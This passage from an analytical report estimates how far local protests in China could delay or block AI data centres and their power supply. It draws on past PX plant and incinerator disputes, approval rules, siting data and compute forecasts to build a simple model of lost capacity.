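Five planned PX plants, in Xiamen, Ningbo, Kunming, Maoming and Jinshan, met large protests and did not open at their proposed sites. Only the Xiamen project was revived elsewhere. All three contested incinerators with known outcomes, at Liulitun, Panyu and Yuhang, opened or had a replacement under way, though Yuhang's stayed on its original site. In total, four of the eight projects were built or being replaced. Across the PX industry, new plants replaced the lost capacity many times over, and the incineration industry ended up with too much capacity. For facilities that can go in many places, a reasonable estimate is therefore that half to all of the capacity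 lost to protest is replaced.

The four projects that came back were delayed by an average of nearly four years, with about five years each for Xiamen and Liulitun, four for Panyu and one for Yuhang. That average is likely to be too high for a typical project, since famous disputes probably last longer than ordinary ones. The national incineration figures suggest a delay of about two years. PX took longer. Its 2019 surge came five to seven years after officials dropped or shelved the Ningbo, Kunming and Maoming plants.

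| Type of facility | Share of blocked capacity rebuilt | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PX, same project | One of five plants | 5 years |
| PX, whole industry | All | 5–7 years |
| Incinerators | Nearly all | 1–5 years per plant, about 2 nationally |
| Inland nuclear power stations | None inland | More than 15 years so far |
| Nu River dams | None on the river | More than 20 years so far |

The PX delay was long partly because different companies from those that lost sites built the replacement capacity. Sinopec, which was behind the plants in Ningbo, Maoming and Jinshan, held 44% of national capacity at the end of 2013 and 17% at the end of 2023. Polyester makers first had to raise the money, gain access to crude oil and build whole refineries. An industry with many companies able to build on already approved sites would probably have recovered much sooner.

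## Data centres and their power supply

Residents are not known to have stopped any data centre in mainland China, and no known protest against one has matched the scale of those against PX plants and incinerators. People may have little reason to object, little chance to object, or no way to make an objection public. The lack of protest should last if people have little reason to object, but a change in the disclosure rules or one frightening accident could end it quickly if they lack only the chance.

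### Reasons to object

Data centres have some of the drawbacks that led people to protest against other facilities, but they do not raise the fear of being poisoned, which was the most powerful motive.

| Possible grievance | Data centres | Facilities that drew protests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | No widely feared danger | Cancer, explosions, dioxins, radiation |
| Noise | Constant hum from cooling equipment | Rarely the main complaint |
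| Water | Cooling may compete with farms in dry regions | Fear of polluted water, as in Yuhang |
| Land | Farmland and pasture | Worst at dams, which flood whole villages |
| Household power bills | The state sets the price | Not an issue |
| Jobs | Many during construction, fewer afterwards | Some jobs, but tax revenue often went elsewhere |
| Distance from homes | From city districts to open grassland | From 300 metres to about 20 km |

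Data centres store diesel for backup generators, and sometimes large batteries, both of which can burn, but they store nothing as dangerous as benzene or uranium. Outside China, the nearest thing to a health scare is over infrasound, which is too low-pitched to hear, and few people would join a large street protest about it. Some people blame it for headaches, insomnia, nausea and anxiety, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers face increasing complaints about inaudible but 'felt' infrasound*.

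A rumour about radiation may be a bigger risk for Chinese officials. City residents have often opposed phone masts and substations for fear of radiation, and the government's list of projects that need environmental review puts large power lines under the heading "nuclear and radiation". The dispute over paraxylene (PX) plants showed that even inaccurate fears can draw large protests.

Fear also affects people much further away than nuisance does. In Dalian, 12,000 people protested against a plant 20 km from the city centre. The hum of a data centre bothers only people close enough to hear it, a range that EESI, an American environmental institute, puts at hundreds of feet.

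A simple calculation gives a similar result. According to a 2023 noise guide from Beijing's environment bureau, sound from a small source falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A fan that measures 80 decibels at 10 metres would measure about 50 at 320 metres. A hundred identical fans would be 20 decibels louder, or about 70, though walls and buildings in between would reduce that. China's night-time limit for residential districts is 45 decibels. A large, badly shielded data centre could therefore keep people awake several hundred metres away, but probably not several kilometres.

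A few neighbours can still prompt official action where regulators are accountable to them. In Clondalkin, west Dublin, the Irish environmental regulator opened an investigation after 12 noise complaints about one data centre, according to The Irish Times' *An unrelenting hum* (2026). One resident heard the noise through ear plugs and headphones.

Water is a more serious grievance in northern China. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) notes that cooling could worsen water shortages in the already dry north and west, and that Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu now require data centres to use water more efficiently. *From potato farms to data centres* (Lee, 2026) reports concern about water and livelihoods in Ulanqab, where data centres are replacing potato farms and grazing land. The effect on groundwater is uncertain because irrigated potatoes also need a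 lot of water, and a data centre could use more or less than the field it replaces, depending on how it cools its chips.

Farmland is also being lost outside remote regions. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* reports that Huawei and three state telecom companies are taking over former rice fields on a 760-acre island in the Yangtze at Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. Farmers who lose fields usually argue about compensation, though, which officials can settle with money while keeping the project. This older kind of Chinese protest rarely stops construction.

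Data centres create many construction jobs but fewer permanent ones, which are more specialised. Andrew Stokols, a researcher at Singapore Management University, told AFP that data centres do not necessarily have a "huge spillover effect" on local employment. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5% of China's data centre specialists were in the north, east and south of the country, so western towns may have to bring in many of the people who run the equipment. But people are more likely to be indifferent to a project that offers few jobs and poses little danger than to risk arrest protesting against it.

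### Whether data centres can raise household bills

Higher electricity bills worry many Americans, but they are much less likely to turn Chinese households against data centres, because provincial governments, not the market, set household tariffs under national rules. Since 2012 most households have had a tariff with three rates that rise with use. The basic rate is meant to cover all the electricity used by about 80% of homes. The second rate is slightly higher, and the heaviest users pay about 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour more than the basic rate.

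In October 2021 the NDRC told industrial and commercial users to buy power at market prices but kept households and farms on government-set tariffs. Businesses also pay more for power than it costs to supply them, which subsidises households. A data centre that pays the full business rate may therefore help to keep its neighbours' bills down. In Ulanqab, where companies pay very little for power, this contribution is probably small.

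Data centres could still push up costs indirectly. They can raise the market price that local shops and factories pay for electricity, and if supply costs rose for long enough, the government might raise household tariffs too. But officials normally have to hold a public hearing before they change those tariffs, and people would blame the government for the increase. Officials therefore have a strong reason to make businesses or state power companies absorb the cost.

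Data centres also use little of China's electricity so far. Ye cites estimates that they use between 0.9% and 2.7% of the total and have accounted for only 3% of the growth in demand since 2022. Factories' use grew by 300 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than most estimates of what all data centres in China use. Forecasts of data centres' use in 2030 range from BNEF's 329 terawatt-hours, or 2.4% of the national total, to the 700 terawatt-hours, or 5.3%, that Caixin Global reports. Even growth to 700 terawatt-hours would add less to demand than two years of factory growth at the 2024 pace.

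Local effects could be larger. BNEF finds that power supply is already a bottleneck in some parts of China, where grid connections take longer to build than data centres, according to The Star. If a shortage led to power cuts, a fixed tariff would not protect residents from them, and they might well ask why data centres still had electricity.

### Which approvals a data centre needs

Neighbours get a formal say mainly when a project needs a full environmental impact report. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's national catalogue, *建设项目环境影响评价分类管理名录（2021年版）* (2020), determines which projects need one. None of its 173 entries, which range from pig farms to nuclear power stations, covers data centres, and projects outside the catalogue need no environmental assessment.

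| Project | Assessment required |
| --- | --- |
| Data centre | None |
| Offices and standard factory buildings | Short statement, only in certain sensitive areas |
| Ground-based solar farm above 6 megawatts | Short statement |
| Power line or substation, 100 to under 500 kilovolts | Short statement, but a full report from 330 kilovolts near homes or in other sensitive areas |
| Power line or substation, 500 kilovolts and above | Full report |
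| Groundwater pumping, 10,000 cubic metres a day or more | Full report |
| Coal-fired power station | Full report |
| PX plant, waste incinerator, nuclear fuel plant or large dam | Full report |

Every kind of facility in the last row has drawn major protests, and their developers must all consult the public. Data centre developers do not have to, which matters because official notices started some of the best-known disputes, including those in Yuhang and Heshan.

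The equipment around a data centre can trigger an environmental assessment. When parts of a project fall under several entries, the developer must file what the strictest entry requires. A campus that builds its own 500-kilovolt substation or pumps a lot of groundwater as part of the project would need a full report. Developers can often avoid this if a grid company builds the substation as a separate project.

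A provincial regulator who thinks an unlisted project should have an environmental assessment can propose one, but the ministry in Beijing decides. The Beijing Ecology and Environment Bureau's draft local rules, *《建设项目环境影响评价分类管理名录》北京市实施细化规定（2021年本）* (2021), took the same approach. Unlisted projects would in principle be exempt, though district officials could argue for reviewing new industries that affect the environment. The draft also excluded backup diesel generators from the entry for power stations, which removed the most obvious way to bring a data centre under review.

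The rules could still change, because the ministry is revising the national catalogue, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment. Adding an entry for data centres would do more than almost any other reform to give their neighbours a say. But in August 2026 Shanghai extended its own list, which is based on the 2021 catalogue, until August 2031.

Developers need several other approvals, but most concern the state's interests more than the neighbours'. Zhong Lun's *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry* (2023) explains that companies selling data centre services need a telecom licence. Officials also review how efficiently a new data centre will use power and water. In Shanghai, experts screen proposals before the city lists those that meet its construction rules. Many cities post building plans before issuing a planning permit, so some neighbours will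 learn of a project that way, although a drawing of a plain building with rooftop cooling units is easy to ignore.

BNEF reports that large data centres now need national approval before construction can begin. This requirement could give residents more influence than the expropriation rules, which protect only people who lose land. If officials also apply the 2012 rules on social stability risk assessment to these projects, expected opposition will become a formal reason to refuse one.

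Fast construction also leaves residents less time to object. Builders in China usually finish a data centre in 6 to 12 months, and Caixin Global reports that a modular one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. Most of the projects on which officials have given way to protesters were ones where little or no main construction had taken place. A chemical plant can stay at that stage for years, but neighbours of a modular data centre may not notice it until the companies have spent most of the money.

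### Where the data centres are

In *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, Irene and Nick, who write for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argue that most of China's data centre capacity is still near rich eastern cities, although East Data, West Computing gives the impression that the country is moving its data centres to places where almost nobody lives. They use 2025 data from a research institute under the industry ministry to rank provinces by their share of the country's AI chips. The top ten, in order, are Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong.

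Irene and Nick describe the usual data centre site as a cheaper district just outside a big city, and the locations of the official hubs partly support this. Three of the eight hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the Pearl River Delta, and a fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the two largest cities in the west. Irene and Nick also doubt that cheap power should draw companies west, citing an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility because chips and construction cost so much more.

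A province's rank does not show how many people live beside its data centres, because a site in a rich coastal province can still have few neighbours. Much of Hebei's capacity is in and around Zhangjiakou, a large, mostly rural area north-west of Beijing. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes one group of data centres in Zhangbei county, among wind and solar farms, and another in Huailai, just across the border from Beijing. Guangdong's designated cluster is in Shaoguan, well north of Guangzhou.

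The ranking is also out of date for at least one province. Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years and reached 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). China Daily reported in June that the region had about one seventh of the national total. Inner Mongolia is unlikely to still be fifth, because four other provinces would each need at least as much, leaving less than a third of the country's compute for everywhere else.

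The average data centre will become more remote as capacity grows. BNEF finds that more than half of planned capacity is now in the north and north-west, and expects that area to become China's largest source of computing capacity by 2028. But BNEF expects the area to have only about a third of the country's operating capacity in 2030.

A data centre's exposure to protest also depends on the type of work it does. An Alibaba Cloud manager told Caixin that companies are moving AI training west for cheap energy, while inference, the work of running finished models for users, is moving east to be near those users. Training clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips are therefore going to the places where protest is least likely. Inference data centres are more exposed, though many are fairly small.

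In Shanghai, for example, the first four projects on a list of approved proposals from the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) each have 3,000 racks and a designed power of 18 megawatts. One is in Zhangjiang, a busy technology district, and another is in Minhang, a populous suburb. Buildings of that size could easily annoy their neighbours. But losing one would matter much less than losing a gigawatt campus on the grassland, and the companies could probably find space in another building nearby.

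### What residents say

Most residents quoted in news reports approve of the data centres near them. In Guian, Guizhou, a shopkeeper told AFP that the area "used to be a barren mountain" before development brought better transport and more business. A pancake seller credited the development with two new universities. Another local, Li Xixiu, said everyone in the neighbourhood could now find work nearby instead of having to leave. A woman in Ulanqab whose family sells 10-yuan meals to construction workers asked, "How can this not be good?" in a Bloomberg story that The Star republished.

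These people may well be sincere. New roads, steady customers and work close to home are real benefits in poor places, and many people there have seen their towns change quickly. But three of the four run shops or food stalls, so they gain more than most from the arrival of construction workers. Reporters looking for interviews near a building site at lunchtime will meet many people like them and few of the farmers who used to work the land.

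Fear of the authorities distorts the answers in a less obvious way, because residents who dislike a data centre can decline to talk and the reader never learns how many did. State media also filter the accounts they publish. For example, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026), a Global Times article, centres on a local graduate who found a job at a data centre in her home town.

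Some people still speak out despite the controls. A Heshan farmer complained to a journalist that officials had taken land without paying, and an employee of Maoming's petrochemical company openly doubted that the city government could prevent leaks. People talk more freely when many of their neighbours share the complaint. If opposition in Guian or Ulanqab were as widespread as it was in Maoming, visiting reporters would probably hear some of it.

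CBS News interviewed farmers in Inner Mongolia for its November report. The most useful evidence would come from questions that do not ask people to judge government policy. Farmers can say how deep their wells are this year, or how much they were paid for a field, without sounding like dissidents, so quiet dissatisfaction would be easiest to find by asking about wells and compensation.

### Complaints without protests

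There is no widely reported Chinese counterpart to the noise dispute in Clondalkin. This is weak evidence that data centres in China do not disturb their neighbours. People in Chinese cities usually report noise to a government hotline or the local environment bureau, which seldom publish individual complaints. They may also complain about "fans" or "equipment" without knowing that the building houses a data centre. Newspapers are also unlikely to cover a noise problem that a landlord fixes by moving a cooling unit.

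In 2026 residents of Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, protested against a data centre that a Chinese company was building there. This suggests that Chinese developers can provoke opposition like any others. Malaysians can complain in public with much less risk than people in China, so the protest fits the idea that some Chinese residents have hidden grievances. But it is one case, in a place with a different government and different land rules, and it cannot show how a Chinese mayor would respond.

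### Land for wind, solar and power lines

The power supply takes up much more land than the data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, according to Caixin Global, and new data centres in the hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Supplying 80% from solar alone would take about 4.4 gigawatts of panels on roughly 88 square kilometres, nearly 30 times the area of the Wuhu island. This assumes that the panels produce the equivalent of 1,600 hours of full output a year and take up two hectares per megawatt.

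Real projects need less new land than this. Wind turbines leave most of the ground between them free for grazing, and companies can meet the rule by buying green energy certificates from existing wind and solar farms. Some western regions also have surplus renewable power. But the calculation shows why the buildout could still affect many farmers and herders, even if few people live near its data centres.

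Villagers and developers have already clashed over land for solar farms in Yulin, a coal and solar centre in the north of Shaanxi province. The Shaanxi Department of Ecology and Environment's *陕西省生态环境厅审批环境影响评价文件的建设项目目录（2024年本）* (2024) requires provincial approval for the environmental assessments of solar farms of 500 megawatts or more. But the national catalogue requires only a short statement for a solar farm of any size, so the developer does not have to consult the public. Villagers' main protection is their right to the land, which officials can weaken by pressing the village collective to lease it out.

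Herders in Inner Mongolia have long fought energy companies. In May 2011 a coal truck killed Mergen, a herder who was trying to stop trucks from crossing pasture. Thousands of people, many of them students, protested in several towns. A court quickly sentenced the driver to death, and officials promised to deal with the damage mining did to grazing land. They also put schools and towns under heavy guard. The government's response resembled "compromise with discipline", but its concessions barely affected the industry, and coal mining continued.

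Because of that history, a data centre dispute could escalate faster in Inner Mongolia than at any other hub. Herders who lose pasture to fenced solar arrays or new power lines have much the same grievance as those who lost it to mines, and ethnic tension makes officials more nervous. Protest there would be dangerous and would draw Beijing's attention. It would probably bring some families better compensation and others prison sentences before it got a project removed.

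Disputes over solar farms are also a weak way to limit compute, because officials can move a farm a few kilometres and a data centre connected to the grid does not depend on any single one. Residents have a better chance of stopping a coal-fired plant, which needs a full environmental impact report and whose smoke can frighten a whole town, as in Yinggehai, where protesters halted one for a time. Power lines fall somewhere in between. A long line crosses many villages, any of which can delay it, and many data centres in western China need lines to reach them.

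Disputes over land for energy projects are more likely to raise costs and slow grid connections than to cancel data centres, but they may still be the most common form of resistance to the buildout. Energy projects may account for some of the recent rise in protests over land seizure.

### Projects cancelled for lack of customers

*Public opposition may be the best defense against an AI infrastructure bubble*, by Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, reports that China cancelled more than 100 data centre projects between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025 in response to overcapacity. Opposition from residents was apparently not the cause. Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's count of nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024, with almost 400 more planned or under construction. If the two counts cover similar projects, the cancellations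 equalled about a quarter of those planned or under construction.

Local governments were eager to attract data centres and offered subsidies, often before anyone had found customers, which left some centres underused. One centre more than 20 km outside a western city had filled less than half of its racks, and its installed servers were busy less than 30% of the time, yet it cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. Many eastern companies did not want to send their work so far away because of the transmission delay, and some western centres had ordinary servers when customers wanted AI chips.

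Beijing has tried to limit the waste. In its 2024 action plan on data centres, the central government told cities whose data centres were less than half full to stop planning large new ones, and steered big projects to the designated hubs. The newer requirement for national approval has the same purpose. Demand has also grown since then, and empty space is now unevenly spread. Zhang Yiyi reports that 460,000 of the 720,000 racks companies have built in Ulanqab are in operation. Some of the rest may be waiting for chips.

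Forecasters who count cancelled projects could mistake overcapacity for public opposition. They could also make the opposite mistake, because a mayor who dropped a data centre after complaints would have good reason to blame weak demand. Location can help tell the two apart, since overcapacity should mainly end remote projects in places with many empty racks, while public opposition should mainly end projects near homes in cities where data centres are full. If a project were cancelled in a crowded part of Shanghai while other companies were still looking for space nearby, it would be worth checking whether residents had opposed it.

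In a lesson for Americans drawn from China's experience, Angela Zhang argues that delays caused by local opposition can force developers to say who will use a data centre and whether it will ever pay for itself, which could prevent a bubble. She also argues that opposition gives citizens some influence over AI companies, and that slower growth would give workers and institutions more time to adapt.

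Zhang's first argument is weaker than it looks, because neighbours object to the projects they can see and hear, whether or not those projects are wasteful. In China, those would mostly be urban data centres with plenty of customers, while the emptiest data centres are often in places with few residents to object. Local opposition did not prevent a glut of incinerators either. Developers who expect a fight may plan more carefully, as she hopes, but a lender who asks for signed customers would test a project's finances more directly.

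Idle data centres in China could make it easier for residents to stop new ones. Officials are most likely to give way when they lose little by it, and a city with thousands of idle racks loses little by dropping one more data centre. Residents therefore have the best chance of success where cancelling a project would hardly affect China's compute.

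## Putting local resistance into a forecast of Chinese compute

Most published forecasts of Chinese compute don't quantify local opposition. They focus on chips, which is reasonable as long as China has more than enough sites to run the chips it has. A forecaster can test whether this holds by estimating how much site capacity opposition might remove and comparing that with China's spare capacity.

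### How forecasters treat opposition in China

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the most explicit assumption in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. They write that the Chinese system "can override local opposition" and that China has "more than enough power and land" for all the chips it is likely to make. Officials can override opposition, as they did at the Pubugou dam, but they gave way at Heshan and Lianyungang. A forecaster needs to know how often officials do each, and the report gives no estimate.

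Their financial model covers ten countries but not China, so it does not help here. It estimates what a 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth to its owner over its life. An American one would be worth about $10 billion, and a one-year delay would cost its owner $543 million, a bigger loss than if electricity prices doubled. In their ranking of the ten countries, an extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth.

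The model counts opposition only as delay, and its timelines start once a project has its main permits. They leave out site selection and early planning, when Smolaks found that most American cancellations happen. Elsewhere, the report that presents the model treats American opposition as a growing threat. Its comparison of the two countries therefore relies on measurements of opposition in the United States but on an assumption about opposition in China.

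Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers combine satellite images, permits and company disclosures with models to estimate each site's power, compute and cost. They project when a building will open from how long earlier ones took. At the Ulanqab campus, Epoch AI found that the first buildings took about a year from land clearing to operation and expects the next group to take about two. The times for earlier buildings would reflect any opposition that had already slowed construction, but not a protest that stopped the next building. Epoch AI's profiles of the campuses in Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei do not mention local opposition.

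The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop, written by forecasters. Its numbers for China come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which expects China to keep about 12 or 13% of the world's AI compute through 2027. Dean bases this on estimates of chip production and smuggling, and assumes that export controls "stay poorly enforced". He does not account for sites or the people who live near them.

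The AI Futures Project defended this approach in *Why America Wins*, which accepts that China has a big advantage in energy but argues that "the need for energy is downstream of the need for AI chips". Extra power stations do little for a country without enough chips, and by the same logic it loses little if residents block a few buildings.

Europe 2031's later *Compute Forecast* reuses much of this work and relies on "historical growth rates, supply chain bottlenecks and announced data center projects". It puts China's share at 11% in 2026 and about 15% by 2031. Announced projects are a risky input if opposition matters, since companies announce many sites they never build.

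Some forecasters do count local opposition outside China. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected 30 to 50% of the large data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026). It blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition together, so we cannot tell from the figure how much opposition contributed. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), who track data centres for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reject a similar claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 will be late or cancelled, and recommend checking each project's filings instead.

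### Whether China is shorter of chips or of sites

A country's compute is limited by whichever is scarcer, chips or powered buildings to run them in. Losing ten buildings would reduce China's compute by a tenth if it had 100 finished buildings and enough chips to fill 150, but would not reduce it at all if it had 150 buildings and chips for only 100.

The evidence that chips are scarcer is strong. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a summary of its research, estimates that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, its share could be around 1% by 2028.

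Memory is the immediate problem for China's AI buildout. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor, and export controls limit China's supply. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more, but by then each gigabyte will support nine times as much compute in an Nvidia chip as in a Huawei one.

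Other analysts also see access to chips as the main limit on China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia, and that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, takes the same view of chips in its two scenarios for 2028.

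The forecasts that ignored opposition have also been roughly right so far. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s, and Dean's projections for the same date imply about 2.2 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

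Idle space is the best direct evidence about sites. In Ulanqab, about 260,000 racks, or 36% of those built, stood idle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, cites an occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district. Some idle racks are unsuitable for AI chips, which need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers, but companies can refit old buildings. At Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, workers added chillers to three existing buildings within a few months, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

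China also has plenty of electricity overall. If its 2 million H100-equivalents each drew 2 kilowatts, they would use about 35 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.4% of the 9,500 terawatt-hours the country generated in 2023. But BNEF has already found some local shortages.

Sites could become scarcer partly because Chinese campuses need a lot of power for the compute they deliver. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent in Ulanqab, 2.1 in Horinger and 5.3 in Zhangbei, where Alibaba uses a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. Dean's world average for 2026 is 0.7, including cooling. China therefore needs several times as much site capacity as the United States for the same compute.

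The other is a change in American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States lets China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. China could not make that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029. At Dean's figure of about a kilowatt per chip, they would need 3 gigawatts, as much as nearly 14 campuses the size of Ulanqab's today. The idle racks in Ulanqab could hold about half of the chips if each rack supplied 6 kilowatts, as in Shanghai's approved projects. So even this many chips would not immediately exhaust China's sites, but they would use up much of the spare capacity.

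Domestic chips would have the same effect more slowly. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its controls poorly. Leaving sites out of a forecast is therefore much harder to justify for 2035 than for 2027.

### A simple model

The steps from objection to lost capacity reduce to a short formula:

**capacity lost = share contested × share of those reversed × share not replaced in time**

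"In time" means before the year the forecast covers. Suppose, for illustration, that residents contest 10% of planned capacity, officials reverse half of that, and companies fail to replace 20% of the lost capacity in time. The loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1% of planned capacity. If companies replaced nothing, it would be 5%.

The next step is to compare the share of sites lost with the spare capacity. If a country has *k* times as many sites as its chips need, total compute falls only when the loss exceeds 1 − 1/*k*. With 50% more sites than the chips need, *k* is 1.5 and the threshold is one third. A 30% loss would then not reduce total compute, while a 40% loss would leave room for only 90% of the chips and cut compute by 10%.

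If the whole country had as much idle space as Ulanqab, the threshold would be 36%. With Horinger's occupancy it would be 24%.

### Using the recorded cases

The share of data centres contested is the hardest number to choose, because there is no known large protest against one in mainland China. PX plants provide a cautious upper limit of about 12%. Two of the 17 projects on Hu's 2014 list drew large protests, and people feared those plants much more than they fear data centres.

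The comparison of ten famous conflicts gives a reversal rate of 70%, and Freedom House's count of concessions in all kinds of protest gives about 3%. The 70% rate belongs with the 12% figure, since both describe large, well-reported protests.

For facilities that can be built in many places, companies eventually replaced between half and all of the lost capacity, so the share not replaced over ten years is between 0 and 50%. The share is much higher over two years, because the contested projects that came back were delayed by nearly four years on average. The high case below therefore assumes that none returns within two years. The middle cases are based on judgement.

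| Case | Contested | Reversed | Not replaced in time | Capacity lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, ten years | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle, ten years | 5% | 30% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Middle, two years | 5% | 30% | 75% | 1.1% |
| High, ten years | 12% | 70% | 50% | 4.2% |
| High, two years | 12% | 70% | 100% | 8.4% |

Even the highest loss is only about a third of the spare capacity that Horinger's occupancy implies. For opposition to use up that spare capacity, residents would have to contest about 34% of planned capacity, officials would have to reverse 70% of the contested capacity, and companies would have to replace none of it. With Ulanqab's spare capacity, residents would have to contest more than half. If China had no spare sites, the high two-year case would cut its compute by about 8%, and the middle case by about 1%.

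The PX case also provides a harsher test. Protest probably caused less than half of the industry's shortfall in 2018, so it cut capacity by less than about 20%. That limit is more than double the highest loss in the table because it includes plants that companies never proposed for fear of protest. A 20% loss would still fall just within Horinger's slack. If a forecast of Chinese compute is wrong because of local resistance, the reason is more likely to be campuses that companies never proposed than a series of cancelled ones.

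### Where the model misleads

The formula uses shares of capacity, which are easy to confuse with shares of sites. The two can differ widely because the data centres most exposed to protest are fairly small ones in cities. Suppose that residents contest one site in ten, that each contested site has 18 megawatts, like those on Shanghai's list, and that the others are as large as the Ulanqab campus. The contested sites then hold less than 1% of the capacity.

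Large campuses cause the opposite error. An average loss of 1% is harmless if capacity is spread over hundreds of sites, but a single campus with 40% of a country's compute and a 2.5% chance of closing produces the same average. The country then has a 39 in 40 chance of losing nothing and a 1 in 40 chance of losing 40% of its compute. The average describes neither outcome, so a forecaster should treat such a campus separately and state the chance of losing it.

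Chinese compute is actually much less concentrated than that. Epoch AI estimates that Ulanqab's campus has 123,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger's 81,000 and Zhangbei's 32,000. Together they hold about 12% of the 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's total. But concentration may increase. Epoch AI expects the Ulanqab campus to reach 388,000 in late 2027, and VNET, the company building it, plans three clusters of about a gigawatt each by 2036.

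Delay also matters much more over short periods. A campus that opens a year late loses a tenth of its possible output over ten years, half over two, and may lose all of it in a forecast for a single year. Carnegie estimates that a year's delay costs about 5% of a data centre's value, but this is the owner's loss over more than a decade. It greatly understates the effect on a country trying to train a particular model in 2027.

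Whether a protest strands chips also depends on its timing. According to the Carnegie paper, chips usually arrive at the end of construction. If residents stop a project early, the owner can send its chips to another building. A protest that closed a running campus would strand its chips for months, but officials have rarely closed anything already running.

### A campus at Tianwan

*AI 2027* describes the kind of campus that the formula handles badly. In its version of mid-2026, China's leader commits fully to AI, begins to nationalise research, and sets up a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power station. The zone houses a huge data centre for DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese AI company, along with secure homes and offices for its researchers. The zone receives over 80% of China's new AI chips, and its share of the country's AI compute reaches 40% by February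 2027 and 70% by the end of that year.

Tianwan is in Lianyungang, the port where residents' protests halted preliminary work on a nuclear reprocessing plant in August 2016. The passage that introduces the zone does not mention residents.

The site also makes sense for its power supply. Wikipedia's *Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant* gives the station's capacity as about 6.6 gigawatts, rising to almost 9 when two reactors now under construction are finished. Dean's projections imply that the zone would need between 5 and 6 gigawatts at the end of 2027. If its chips used as much power as those in Ulanqab, it would need about 16, far more than the station can produce, and new power lines would have to bring the rest across other people's land.

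There is also space nearby. *Nuclear power eyed as backbone for surging energy needs of smart tech* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the station's owner already uses idle land and tidal flats near its reactors for renewable energy, including a 2-gigawatt solar farm at Tianwan. Building on such land would displace few people.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a large protest against the zone and a 50% chance that officials then give way. China would have a 5% chance of losing its main campus. Multiplying that by the 70% of China's compute planned for the campus gives an average loss of 3.5%, but this overstates the damage. If officials gave way before construction, as in 2016, the chips would go elsewhere, and China's buildout would be delayed by some months rather than losing 70% of its compute.

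China would still lose the benefit of concentrating its chips in the zone. The AI Futures Project argues that China can stay close to the United States with a fifth of the compute only if it concentrates its chips in one national effort. A single project can use several sites, but they are harder to connect and guard. In the scenario, American cyberattacks fail to do serious damage partly because so much of China's compute is in one isolated place. A successful protest could therefore affect the scenario even if it barely changed the number of chips China has.

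One objection is that officials would defend a top national priority much more firmly than a fuel plant. Lianyungang was only one of several candidate sites for the plant in 2016, whereas no mayor could suspend a zone that the country's leader had personally chosen. The zone would also be hard to move because it would depend on one power station, as the Pubugou dam depended on its gorge.

Residents might also have less reason to object. Many people feared reprocessing because it involves used nuclear fuel, which a data centre would not handle. Residents already live beside reactors, and the 2016 protest did not stop the station from growing, as work on its two newest ones began afterwards. Officials would also probably keep a secure military-grade campus secret until construction was under way.

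This reply is mostly right. *China's $295 Billion AI Bet* reports that Beijing is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The World Nuclear Association reports that State Grid, China's largest grid company, plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030. But as with the nuclear plants, such plans protect the programme as a whole more than any one site. Leaders can also retreat from policies they have championed, as they did when they ended zero-Covid.

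For a zone chosen by name, a 5% chance that officials would give way after a large protest seems more realistic than 50%. That makes the chance of losing the site about 0.5%. For an ordinary campus that could go in another county, the higher rates from the recorded cases are a better guide.

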